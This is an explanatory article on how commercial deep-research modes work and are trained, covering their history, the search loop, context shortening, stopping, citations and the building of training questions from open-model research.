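# Deep-research modes in commercial AI products: how models are trained for multi-step web search and how well they work

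## What deep-research modes are and how they came about

A deep-research mode is a feature of an AI product that takes one request, runs many web searches and returns a long report with citations. This takes minutes, compared with seconds for an ordinary chatbot reply. The mode is called "deep research" in ChatGPT and Gemini and "Research" in Claude and Perplexity, according to TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026). People use it to compare products, look into a company before a deal, or learn the basics of an unfamiliar subject.

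The companies praise the results of their deep-research modes but explain only briefly how they built them. Outsiders have mostly had to work out for themselves how a model learns to search well and how far anyone should trust its final report.

### The basic terms

Each of these features uses a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. On its own, the model can only produce more text, so it needs tools to reach the web. In each tool call, the model writes a request for one action in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* lists three web actions: `search` sends a query, `open_page` loads a page, and `find_in_page` looks for something within it. A separate tool runs code.

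A search agent is a language model that chooses a search or reading action, receives the result and chooses again, until it stops and writes its answer. The full record of one run (the reasoning, the tool calls, the results and the final answer) is called a trajectory.

Trajectories get long, but a model can only take a limited amount of text into account at once. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *o3-deep-research* lists a window of 200,000 tokens for the model of that name, roughly the length of one or two long novels. Google's models had a window of a million tokens when its deep-research feature launched. Even a large window can fill up, since a run can bring in hundreds of web pages.

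A model trained only to predict text is not very good at research. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and two kinds matter here. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example trajectories. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and receives a score for each, and the training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

The last part is orchestration, the software around the model that plans, splits up work, manages the context window and calls other models. A report could be good because of the model's training or because of the orchestration, and readers can't tell which.

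### What sets the mode apart

A plain chatbot answers from what the model retained from training and what the user typed. According to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a standard model generates and outputs, while the agent plans, searches, reads and iterates before it outputs. Google estimates that a typical run of its standard agent makes about 80 search queries and costs $1 to $3, while the more thorough version makes up to about 160 and costs $3 to $7. Most runs should finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is an hour.

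In the simplest form of chatbot web search, called one-shot search, the software turns the question into a query and gives the top results to the model, which writes a short answer from them. Deep research adds a loop, in which later queries depend on what earlier ones found. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* recommends search for quick facts and deep research for depth.

In October 2026, Mikah Sargent asked four of these products, for TWiT.tv, about fitting a heat pump in a Sacramento home, including the rebates, the tax credits and what to ask an installer. A single search might find the local utility's rebate page, which might mention a state programme that the user has never heard of. A one-shot search writes its answer at that point, whereas a search agent can first look up the programme, discover that its money has run out, and search for whatever replaced it.

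Since 2024, ordinary chat models have also become able to run several searches in a row while they reason, so this ability no longer distinguishes deep-research modes. Those modes still differ in allowing more time and searches and in producing a report at the end. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* (February 2026) judged that targeted queries to a capable reasoning model are often more reliable in everyday use, because a longer text has more room for mistakes. This was a journalist's untested judgement, but the concern is reasonable.

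Deep-research modes read websites, while other agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, act on them by filling in forms, pressing buttons and buying things. OpenAI released Operator shortly before its deep research mode. In ChatGPT, OpenAI limits deep research to read actions even in the apps a user has connected, so it can search a document store but cannot change anything there. In July 2025, the company combined the two abilities in a product called ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model that combines deep research's multi-step investigation with Operator's control of a remote browser. OpenAI had to train the model to ask the user before completing a purchase or sending an email, a precaution that is much less necessary for a read-only tool. The original deep-research option stayed in the menu alongside ChatGPT agent.

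### From WebGPT to a standard feature

Most of the parts of a deep-research mode existed by December 2021, when OpenAI researchers published WebGPT. They gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll and copy quotations. They first trained it to imitate people answering questions with that browser, then improved it using people's preferences between pairs of answers. WebGPT, which remained a research project, wrote answers of about a paragraph, with references.

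Google released the idea as a product called Deep Research on 11 December 2024, and the name stuck. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) announced the feature for paying subscribers, in English, on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini drew up a research plan for the user to revise or approve, then spent a few minutes searching, reading and searching again based on what it had learned. Moving to a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, later made the feature cheap enough to offer much more widely.

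OpenAI followed less than eight weeks later, on 2 February 2025, with a feature of the same name. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it used a version of o3, a reasoning model the company had not yet released, that was optimised for web browsing and data analysis and trained by reinforcement learning. Runs took 5 to 30 minutes. They were also expensive to serve, so OpenAI widened access slowly. Subscribers to the top plan got up to 100 queries a month at launch. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got access on 25 February, and free users got five queries a month on 24 April, when OpenAI added a lighter version based on the smaller o4-mini.

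Other companies soon followed, and deep research went from an unusual feature to a standard one in about four months. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its own Deep Research in mid-February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI released DeepSearch with its Grok 3 model the same month, and Anthropic added Research to Claude in April.

Outside developers waited longer for OpenAI's model because the company at first kept it out of its API, the interface through which other people's software can call a model. Tech.co's *What Is OpenAI's New Deep Research Feature?* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was still reconsidering how it assessed the risk of AI being used for persuasion. The API versions, `o3-deep-research` and `o4-mini-deep-research`, are dated 26 June 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that both shut down on 23 July 2026 and recommends `gpt-5.6-sol`, a general model, as the replacement.

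### Current versions

In February 2026, ChatGPT's deep research switched from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder, which cited an OpenAI post on X. The same update let users restrict searches to chosen websites and interrupt a run. The feature was still on GPT-5.2 in April, although GPT-5.4 was out, according to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*. OpenAI now says on its help page that the feature uses "the latest models" and that users can pick an older one, but it doesn't name them.

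On 9 September 2026, OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT Work and Codex, where agents carry out longer office and programming tasks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, users can steer a run there while it is in progress, and the result can be an editable document, presentation or spreadsheet. The entry does not specify the model used. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 21 September to 30 October list no further changes to the feature, although GPT-6 became available in the ordinary chat tab during that period.

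Google's versions are easier to track, at least for developers. In December 2025 the company released a rebuilt agent, based on Gemini 3 Pro, through its API. On 21 April 2026 it replaced that agent with two, both based on Gemini 3.1 Pro (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026, *Deep Research Max*). Deep Research is faster and cheaper. Deep Research Max uses more computation to search and refine the report, and Google suggests it for jobs that run overnight. As of 1 November 2026 these were the only two versions in Google's documentation. Its code samples use the newer Gemini 4 Argon only for follow-up questions after the report is finished.

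The model behind a product name can change, so a test result is nearly useless without a date and a version. "ChatGPT deep research", for example, used a version of o3 in March 2025 and GPT-5.2 in March 2026.

### What the companies have disclosed

A deep-research feature can use a model trained specially for the task or a general model directed by surrounding software. For its early version, OpenAI trained a version of o3 for the task. Google combined special training with new software. Its *Gemini Deep Research* describes training Gemini models to break a problem down, carry out the research and write it up, and building software to keep long runs going when a step fails. ZenML's *Building Gemini Deep Research*, a second-hand account of the team's work, also says that Google post-trained custom versions of Gemini. For the December 2025 agent, Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with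 Gemini Deep Research*, credit "scaling multi-step reinforcement learning for search", but Google has disclosed little else about the method.

Anthropic's fullest account of its deep-research mode, an engineering post from June 2025, is mainly about orchestration. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 gave parts of the question to other agents running Claude Sonnet 4, both general models, and the engineers said they improved the system mainly by rewording its prompts. Perplexity's launch announcement described the loop of searching and reading but not the model's training. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach this general model to use tools, including web browsing.

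| Company and period | What the company has disclosed | Specially trained, or general with orchestration? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from February 2025 | A version of o3 trained by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks; later a lighter version of o4-mini | Specially trained |
| OpenAI, from February 2026 | GPT-5.2, then "the latest models" | Unclear |
| Google, from December 2024 | Gemini models trained to plan, research and write up, plus software for long runs | Both |
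| Google, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, with reinforcement learning for multi-step search | Specially trained |
| Google, from April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google says it taught to weigh conflicting sources, without saying how | Probably specially trained |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 directing several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | General with orchestration |
| Perplexity, February 2025 | A loop of searching, reading and reasoning | Unclear |
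| xAI, July 2025 | Grok 4, trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | General model with search training |

The last row shows a problem with the question itself, because a product can run on a "general model" and still owe a great deal to search training if the company included search tasks in that model's training. OpenAI may well have done this, since pointing developers from a specialised model to a general one makes most sense if the general one has learned the same skill. That is an inference about the API, and it doesn't settle what runs inside ChatGPT, where The Decoder was still describing a separate deep-research agent in April 2026.

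### Why the detail comes from open models

These disclosures leave out the training questions, the scoring rules, the amount of training and what the developers tried and dropped, so nobody could rebuild the product from them. Such details have to come from open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Groups that release open search agents often publish a technical report describing the training method and experiments that remove one part of it at a time. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, from September 2025, is a well-known example. Outsiders can run such a model and check the claims made about it, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with the version of o3 that the company first used for deep research.

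Conclusions drawn from open models may not hold for commercial ones. Open search agents are usually much smaller than the models in commercial products, and a technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one that already plans well. The search tools also differ. Google can train and run its agent on its own search engine, while an academic group may have to use a paid search service or a stored copy of Wikipedia. A company that found something much better than the published methods would also have good reason to keep it secret.

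OpenAI's description of its training dates from February 2025 and concerns a model that ChatGPT's deep research stopped using by default a year later. Applying this description to today's product is therefore also an inference, even though it comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI and Google have both said that they used reinforcement learning on multi-step search to train their products, so their models' behaviour probably changed in ways similar to those seen in open projects that use such training. Outsiders can only guess which questions the companies trained on and what exactly they rewarded.

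## How a research run proceeds, step by step

Suppose a woman who runs 40 diesel school buses in Minnesota asks a deep-research mode, "Should we go electric?" The pages and figures in this example are invented. The steps follow OpenAI's and Google's descriptions of their products, with details from open search agents where the companies give none.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can be lost |
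|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | The request | A fuller request | A need the user never mentions |
| Planning | The fuller request | A list of things to find out | A question nobody thinks to add |
| Writing queries | The plan and the history so far | Search phrases | Pages that use different words |
| Choosing results | Titles, addresses and snippets | A few pages to open | A good page with a dull snippet |
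| Reading | A page | Its text, or an extract | Tables, footnotes and qualifications |
| Noting gaps and searching again | The history so far | The next thing to look for | A gap that wrongly looks filled |
| Shortening the history | Everything so far | A summary | Exact figures and their sources |
| Stopping | The history and the remaining budget | A decision to write | Whatever the next search would have found |
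| Writing | The history | A report | Doubts, and disagreements between sources |
| Attaching citations | Claims and pages | Links | The match between a claim and its page |

### Before the first search

The bus manager's request leaves out most of the important details, such as how far the buses drive and whether the district has money for chargers. ChatGPT may ask about these first. According to OpenAI's developer guide, ChatGPT used an intermediate model "like gpt-4.1" for these questions. An intermediate model then rewrote the request and answers as a longer set of instructions before the deep-research model started work. The guide's sample instructions for the rewriting are to keep every detail the user gave, treat anything unmentioned as open, and prefer original sources to aggregators and blogs.

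In the API, the deep-research models started on whatever text they received, so developers had to add these steps themselves. The guide covers the o3 and o4-mini versions, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The current help page still mentions clarifying questions, but not which model generates them.

ChatGPT then proposes a plan, which the user can edit. For the buses, it might list purchase price, chargers, winter range, repair costs and grants. The manager could delete grants, because she has already applied for them, and add resale value. In Google's API, the agent returns a plan only if the developer asks for one. The developer can then request changes over several rounds before approving it. Correcting a misunderstanding at this stage can keep the agent from spending 20 minutes and some 80 searches on the wrong question.

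### The search loop

The request, the answers and the plan become the start of the run's history, and the loop begins:

```
history = request + clarifications + plan
repeat until the budget runs out:
    thought, action = model(history)
    if action is "write the report":
        return the report
    result = carry_out(action)     # search, open a page, run code
    history = history + thought + action + result
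    if history is nearly full:
        history = shorten(history)
```

Researchers call this cycle of reasoning, action and result ReAct, and most open search agents use some form of it. The model keeps no memory of the run between one pass and the next. Whatever it has found out is in the history, which the software sends to it again each time. (Some products also split the plan among several agents that search in parallel.)

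The first queries for the bus manager might be "electric school bus range cold weather" and "electric school bus cost per mile Minnesota". A model can often send several at once. *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set of tools for an open agent, in which the search tool passes the queries to Google and returns the top ten results for each. The model might skip a manufacturer's press release and open a state agency's report on a winter trial. The report covers range but not repairs, so the model notes this in its reasoning and then searches for repair records from districts that already own electric buses.

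The text of a page can reach the model in different forms. A snippet is the sentence or two that a search engine shows under a result. For the winter trial, it might be "range fell by 30% in cold weather", which leaves out that the figure came from one bus during one very cold week. The full page includes that detail, along with menus, legal notices and a lot of unrelated text, and can easily take up thousands of tokens.

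To produce an extract, a second model reads the page and passes on only what seems relevant. In the tools that Wu and colleagues used, the search agent supplies a web address and a goal, and a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, pulls out the evidence for that goal. This saves a lot of space. But if the goal was "winter range", the extract may omit a footnote about the diesel heaters used on the buses in the trial, and the search agent cannot detect the omission. The final report could cite the page in the same way whether the model had read a snippet, an extract or the whole page.

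### When the history gets too long

Sixty pages of 8,000 tokens each total 480,000 tokens. The 200,000-token window of o3-deep-research would be full after 25 of them, with no room left for reasoning or a report. A million-token window would hold all 60, but the model would have to process earlier pages repeatedly because the software sends the whole history on every pass. If each step adds one page, the model processes 8,000 tokens, then 16,000, then 24,000, and about 14.6 million in total by the sixtieth page. Caching reduces this work by letting the provider reuse computation on text the model has already processed.

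Google's cost estimates suggest that its agent reads far fewer than 60 full pages. A typical run of the standard version uses about 250,000 input tokens, of which 50–70% come from the cache. That leaves 75,000 to 125,000 tokens of new text for about 80 queries, equivalent to 9 to 16 pages of 8,000 tokens each. Unless Google counts web page text separately, the agent must see most of its search results only as snippets or extracts. This is an inference from billing figures, since Google's guide doesn't specify what the agent reads.

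Long histories also seem to make agents perform worse. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) describes agents that accumulate irrelevant text until they fill the context window and have to stop before finishing the task. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in WebSailor-7B, a small open agent with a 32,000-token window. Its successful runs generally fit in the window, while its failed runs often exceeded it. Agents take longer on hard questions and fail them more often anyway, so the window limit can't fully explain the pattern.

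The methods below for shortening a history come from open models.

The most obvious remedy is to summarise the history. In ReSum, when the history nears the limit, a second model condenses it into the evidence so far, the gaps and the next steps. The agent then continues from only the question and that summary. Wu and colleagues tested this on Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's open agent, using BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. With a 32,000-token window and up to 40 tool calls, summarising raised accuracy from 27.7% to 34.5%. With 128,000 tokens and up to 120 calls, the gain was smaller, from 42.2% to 44.5%. Without summaries, the agent had to stop when the window was full, so at least part of the gain comes from being able to keep searching.

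Repeatedly summarising the same material is risky because each round can drop a detail. *AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a detail has a 1% chance of being lost each round, and so a 36.6% chance of surviving 100 rounds (0.99^100). The paper's agent therefore rewrites only part of its history at each step. It either condenses the latest result into a short note or, when a line of search is finished, combines several steps into one note. For example, a note on the buses' winter range could stay unchanged while a dozen failed searches for repair records are reduced to a sentence. After 100 steps, the history averaged about 7,000 tokens, 92% less than an unedited one.

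*LongSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets the model edit any part of its history. The model can leave the history alone, compress a stretch of it, delete a step, or go back to an earlier point and leave a note on why the abandoned path failed. To keep an exact passage from a page, the model gives only the words that mark its beginning and end, and the software copies the text between them, so the model can't miscopy a number. The average history stayed under 15,000 tokens even after 300 steps.

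An example in *LongSeeker* shows how a model can lose track of a source. The question asks for the first prime minister of a landlocked country, and one clue is a 1.16% rise in literacy between 2014 and 2022. By step 16 the model had ruled out Uganda, where the rise was 12.08%, and had compressed the search that pointed to Zimbabwe into a few sentences, which gave Zimbabwe's literacy rates for both years but not the page they came from. It then attributed the figures to step 14, which it had deleted, although they were in the summary of step 15. Such errors do little harm when the answer is one person's name, but they would matter more in a report that needs a source for every figure.

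ReSum shortens the history at a fixed threshold, whether or not that is a good moment. *Traverse* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose when to do it. After each tool call, the software shows the model how many tokens and turns it has left. The model can then call one tool to store a structured summary and clear the rest, and another to look up stored details later. On 185 BrowseComp questions, this method scored 65.2%, compared with 55.0% for automatic summaries triggered at 90% of a 256,000-token window. The model typically first cleared its history after 67 turns when it chose the timing, compared with 217 turns in the automatic version.

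Some of that large difference probably has other causes. The runs in which the model chose the moment averaged 218 turns, against 112 for the others, and Ma and colleagues had trained the model to use this particular tool. The same caution applies to *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), in which an agent with 32,000 active tokens beat others with a 327,000-token window. The agent scored 62.0% on BrowseComp-Plus, a related test, but 20 of those points came from reinforcement learning.

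### How a run decides to stop

In the basic loop, the run ends when the model writes its answer instead of requesting another tool call. Google's guide says only that the agent determines how much searching and reading a request needs. Limits on tool calls, time or money stop runs that would otherwise go on too long. OpenAI's API, for example, had a setting for the maximum number of tool calls before the model returned a result.

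In research tests, a run that hits such a limit usually counts as a failure. Ye and colleagues allowed AgentFold 100 turns, and it was still searching when it reached that limit on more than 20% of the BrowseComp questions they analysed. A company selling a commercial product, however, has good reason to make it return something. The bus manager might get a polished report from a run that used up its budget before finding any repair records, and she would have trouble telling unless the report included a note about it.

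Some open agents add an explicit check. Before it searches, Traverse writes a list of criteria that a correct answer must meet. Once it has a candidate answer, it looks for evidence on each criterion, then accepts the answer or resumes searching with a list of what is still missing. Because the same model produces the answer and checks it, it may well make the same mistake twice. *Harness-Search* (2026) gives the check to a separate agent, which reviews whether the evidence is sufficient before the run can end.

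Both checks are easiest to apply when the question has one short answer, and Ma and colleagues designed their criteria for such questions. "Should we go electric?" doesn't have one short answer. A model could require at least one source for every item in the plan, but a manufacturer's own estimate of repair costs would meet that requirement, and the manager could reasonably want better evidence.

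### Writing the report and attaching citations

When the search is over, the model writes the report from its history, which by then may consist largely of summaries. It can add citations as it writes by putting a marker after a claim. The marker points to a page in the history, and the software turns it into a link. OpenAI said at launch that its model could cite specific sentences or passages from its sources. Anthropic's engineering post of June 2025 instead describes a separate agent that reads the finished report and the documents and works out where each citation belongs.

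Either method needs a record of which page each fact came from. If a summary kept "range fell by 30%" but dropped the address of the state report, the model has to find the page again, leave the claim without a source, or attach a page that looks about right. When citations are added afterwards, the model may also search for any page that seems to agree with a sentence and cite one the sentence wasn't based on. The link would work in either case, but a working link doesn't establish citation support, which means that the page supports the claim.

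### What the user sees and can change

OpenAI's first version showed a sidebar with a summary of the steps taken and the sources used. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that a second model, a version of o3-mini with its own instructions, summarised the reasoning. These summaries could therefore omit parts of the first model's reasoning or get them slightly wrong. Google's API can also send summaries of the agent's reasoning during a run, but only if the developer turns them on.

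These summaries cover a lot of text. Google estimates that a typical run produces about 60,000 output tokens, or very roughly 45,000 words. Few reports are close to that long, so most of the output is presumably reasoning and tool calls.

ChatGPT now shows progress during the run and keeps an activity history afterwards. The finished report opens with a table of contents and a list of sources, according to OpenAI's help page, and users can download it as a Word, PDF or Markdown file.

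ChatGPT users can also limit the search to certain websites, or give those sites priority while still allowing the rest of the web. The bus manager might limit the search to state agencies and school districts to keep out sales material, but she would then miss a local newspaper's story about buses that broke down in January. Giving the agencies and districts priority is probably the better choice.

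If the manager notices during a ChatGPT run that the agent is collecting pages about city buses, she can interrupt it and tell it to stick to school buses, or change which sources it may use. With Google's agent, she can ask follow-up questions about the finished report without starting again. Google also advises users to say in the request how the agent should handle missing data, for example by stating that a figure is unavailable rather than estimating it.

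## Making the questions and the search environment for training

Developers train search agents by having models attempt thousands of research questions, so they need the questions and something to search. OpenAI and Google have published little about either, so the methods below come from open models.

A good training question has an answer that is hard to find by searching but quick to check, such as the minute a goal was scored or the name of a company. It should have exactly one correct answer, because otherwise a model that found a different correct answer would be penalized. The model also shouldn't already know the answer, or it could skip the search and still get full reward.

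Writing such questions by hand, as people did for BrowseComp, is slow and expensive, and training needs far more questions than a test does. The open projects use language models to write them instead.

### Why older question sets are too easy

"Multi-hop" question sets, such as HotpotQA from 2018, contain questions that require combining facts from two or more pages. An invented example is "Where was the director of this film born?", which takes one search for the director and another for the birthplace, and both steps are clear from the question's wording.

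Li, Zhang and Yin (2025) argue in *WebSailor* that such sets are flawed because the path to the answer is fixed in advance and an agent usually needs only one or two rounds of searching. They found a similar problem in the training set of WebDancer, an earlier open agent, where more than half of the successful runs took just two tool calls and almost none took more than ten. With browsing tools, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 90.2% of WebDancer's questions but only 26.3% of BrowseComp's.

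An agent can do very well on these older questions without ever abandoning a line of search or choosing between plausible candidates. The earlier open agents that Li and colleagues tested all scored below 4% on BrowseComp. Weaker underlying models surely explain some of that, but easy training questions probably contributed too.

### Building one question

*WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a question before and after the researchers made it harder. They gave a language model a starting topic, the Brazilian national football team, and let it search and read until it had found enough connected facts. The model went from the 1950 World Cup to one of its referees, George Reader, who later became chairman of Southampton football club. Southampton beat Manchester United in the 1976 English FA Cup final with a goal by Bobby Stokes. The model chose the minute of that goal, the 83rd,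 as the answer to the question.

A search agent could start from almost any of the clues in the first version of the question. These included a World Cup attendance record, the fact that the referee was the oldest ever to officiate at a final, the names of Manchester United and the FA Cup, and the scorer's age at death.

Over five rounds, the model removed the most helpful details and made others vaguer, while keeping the answer the same. Manchester United became a "First Division giant", the record crowd became a World Cup format with no knockout final, and Portsmouth, where Stokes was born, became a "centuries-old Royal Naval stronghold". The model also removed Stokes's age at death.

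Across the whole set, this process reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 86.6% to 67.1% and raised its average number of tool-calling turns from 7.9 to 9.9. The increase in turns is modest, so the blurring seems to have lowered accuracy more than it lengthened the searches.

The finished question may also allow a shortcut, because it still mentions that the match was the monarch's last appearance at such an occasion. An agent that guesses the occasion could search for the last FA Cup final Queen Elizabeth II attended, find the 1976 match and read off the minute, without using the clues about the World Cup, the referee or the naval city. A model that remembered Southampton's win could start even closer to the answer.

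### Closing the shortcuts

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, built their method around holes of this kind. They treat a question as a set of clues and point out that an agent doesn't have to use all of them. Any subset that leaves only one possible answer will do. For an agent that never guesses and knows nothing beforehand, the number of searches has a lower bound:

```
searches needed ≥ the minimum, over every sufficient subset P,
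                  of max( E(P), C(P) )

E(P) = fewest searches that would turn up evidence for every clue in P
C(P) = longest unavoidable chain in which each search
       needs a name or fact found by the one before
```

Because the bound is a minimum over subsets, the easiest subset determines it. A question with ten clues and a long intended path can be solved in one search if a single query, using only words from the question, returns enough evidence. The agent may still need several tries to find that query.

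Deng and colleagues give a real example of each of four kinds of shortcut:

- **One page covers several clues.** A long question about a holding company in the Pacific had the answer Grey Investment Group. The first search returned a snippet with the company's name and several of the facts that the agent was supposed to collect separately.
- **One clue is enough.** A question described a year through four separate events. A search for the first regular colour television broadcast on a major US network was enough to suggest 1951.
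- **The wording is searchable.** A question about a Canadian union leader included his remark that people "want to work, not protest". The agent pasted it into a search and got his name, Jack Munro.
- **The model already knows.** A question led from a coastal town through Julius Caesar and a naval battle to a legendary queen. The model proposed Cleopatra before it had searched for anything.

To avoid these, the FORT method starts from obscure subjects, preferably ones without an English Wikipedia page, and takes facts from different sources, including Google Scholar and Google Maps. It also derives facts that probably don't appear on any single page, such as two artists having performed at the same venue. It then makes the remaining details vaguer. For example, the year 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century", and Hannah becomes a person whose first name is a palindrome.

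A strong search agent then attempts each draft question. If it succeeds in fewer than 30 retrieval calls, the question probably has a shortcut, so the software makes the clues that created it vaguer. For example, one draft about a film mentioned an aircraft shot down by the Soviet Union and an airport with four runways, which gave away the film's release year. The revised question said only that "a certain country" shot the aircraft down during the Cold War, and left out the runways. If the agent can't solve a draft at all, the question may have several answers, so the software makes the vaguest clues more specific.

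Each draft gets at most one round of repair. Among drafts with shortcuts, the average number of retrieval calls rose from 28.7 to 55.6. Repair made 40% of the unsolved drafts solvable.

Loosening clues can let in a second answer. Three annotators checked samples of 50 questions and judged that 96% of the shortcut drafts had a unique answer before repair and 92% after, a difference of two questions that might be chance. Among drafts that the agent at first couldn't solve, the share with a unique answer rose from 72% to 90%. The finished set therefore still contains some questions that could teach a model that a correct answer is wrong.

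### Telling a hard question from a broken one

WebSailor's questions look harder than WebExplorer's. Li and colleagues, who made WebSailor, start from a rare entry in the database Wikidata, move at random from it to related subjects, and write a question about part of the resulting network, making the names and dates vague. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, who made WebExplorer, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35.0% of WebSailor's questions, about half its rate on WebExplorer's.

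But a model can also fail because the question is bad. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions may have more than one answer, and that this partly explains the low scores. One of the two sample questions they print is about a musical piece closely associated with a South American capital. The answer given, "the Rue de Rivoli", is a street in Paris and looks like a mistake.

The number of searches in a run can also be a misleading sign of how much searching a question needs. Deng and colleagues recorded when the correct answer first appeared in each run. On questions from the open set OpenSeeker, successful runs averaged 50.2 retrieval calls, but the answer appeared after an average of 2.5 rounds. Most of the work in those runs was checking or aimless searching, so a model trained on them would see few examples of necessary long searches.

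To test whether this matters for training, Deng and colleagues made sets of 3,000 example runs. Models trained on older open data scored 55.7% on BrowseComp when the runs averaged 30 retrieval calls and 60.7% when they averaged 100. A model trained on FORT runs, also averaging 100 calls, scored 63.9%. Longer runs helped, and closing the shortcuts seems to have added a little more. But each model was tested only once, so chance could account for a good part of the three-point gap between the two sets of 100-call runs. Stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment with a small model, in which removing six of the method's protections lowered the score from 61.9% to 54.9%.

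### Letting the model write its own questions

These methods mostly rely on a strong model to write the questions or supply example runs. In self-play, the same model writes the questions and learns from its attempts to answer them.

Without guidance, a model tends to write bad questions for multi-step search. In *SearchMaster*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3.5-9B write 10,000 questions that were supposed to need several documents. An automated grader judged that only 24.2% did. Another 47.1% mentioned several subjects but needed only a single lookup, and the rest were invalid. Telling the model to build an explicit chain of evidence before writing each question raised the share that needed several documents to 45.6%.

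In SearchMaster, the model starts from a random document and writes eight questions. A frozen copy of the original model throws out those that lack support or that it can answer without searching. The model being trained then attempts each remaining question eight times. A question earns only 0.2 points if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Otherwise its score, before a possible deduction for opening too many documents, is

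```
0.2 + 0.8 × min(h / 10, 1)
```

where h is the number of different searches in the *shortest* successful attempt. If one attempt failed, six succeeded after 12 searches and one got there in three, the question earns 0.44. The formula uses the minimum for the same reason as the FORT bound: one quick success proves that a shortcut exists.

Tan and colleagues compared this formula with a more common rule that favours questions the model gets right about half the time. Under that rule, the questions needed fewer searches as the model improved, until the shortest solutions took only two or three. With the new formula, the shortest solutions continued to take eight to ten searches.

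After 20 rounds using 1,280 starting documents, 78.6% of the model's questions were genuine. Its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, rose from 30.1% to 60.2%. Simple self-play without the evidence chains or the new formula reached 45.2%, so about half of the gain came from self-play itself and the rest from those two additions. The checker is no more capable than the original model, so it could approve errors that it doesn't recognise. By the grader's count, 6.4% of the final questions were still invalid.

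### Collecting runs to imitate

A question and its answer are enough for reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning also needs complete trajectories for the model to copy. Developers usually get these by having a stronger model, called the teacher, attempt the questions and keeping only the runs that end in the right answer.

Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, used this procedure on 15,000 synthetic questions and kept 6,300 runs, or 42%. The projects differ a great deal in how much they rely on imitation:

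| Project | Source of the example runs | Runs used for imitation | Reinforcement learning as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, WebSailor | Open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B | Just over 2,000 | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, WebExplorer | A commercial model | About 13,000, from a pool of 40,000 questions | Yes, on about 12,000 questions |
| Coelho and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 6,300 | Yes, on 10,000 further questions |
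| Deng and colleagues, FORT-Searcher | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40,000 | No |
| Tan and colleagues, SearchMaster | None | None | Yes, on questions the model writes itself |

Imitation alone raised FORT-Searcher's BrowseComp scores by 5.3 to 18.9 points, depending on model size, without any software to manage the context window. A good teacher model is part of the reason, and these gains don't show how much the training questions contributed.

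WebSailor was more selective about its runs, keeping only those with at most 32,000 tokens and more than five tool calls. The models being trained couldn't handle longer histories well, and runs with fewer calls had little planning to copy. WebSailor also discarded the teacher's reasoning, which was long-winded and would have filled the context window, and had another model write a short reason for each action instead.

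That model could see both the action and its result. Its reasons may therefore be neater than anything an agent could have thought before knowing whether a search would work. Li and colleagues don't measure whether this does any harm.

Training usually excludes the text of search results and web pages from the loss calculation, so the model learns to write the reasoning and tool calls but not to predict that text.

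Keeping only correct runs still lets in some lucky guesses. In the older open data with an average of 100 retrieval calls, the model named the answer before finding it in 16.1% of runs, compared with 9.2% for FORT. A model trained on these runs may learn to guess first and look for support afterwards. That habit would be bad in a research report, though it does no harm on a test with one correct answer.

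### Live, frozen and simulated search

Training on the live web gives a model the same kind of search it will use later, but it requires many tool calls. WebExplorer's reinforcement learning used about 12,000 questions with eight attempts at each, and the average attempt grew from 11 tool calls to more than 16. One pass through the questions would take between 1 and 1.5 million calls. Many of these calls also need a second model to produce an extract.

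The live web also changes. A page that held the answer in March may be gone by June, and then the model gets a poor score for a good search. And if two training methods tested a month apart give different results, researchers can't be sure the methods caused the difference.

A frozen copy of the web avoids this. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) provides a free search service over two such copies. One contains about 87 million English pages from ClueWeb22, a collection of popular web pages gathered in 2022. The other has more than 180 million documents from late 2024. The same query always returns the same ranking, usually in under half a second, and an agent can open the page as it was when the copy was made. Researchers must sign a licence to use ClueWeb22.

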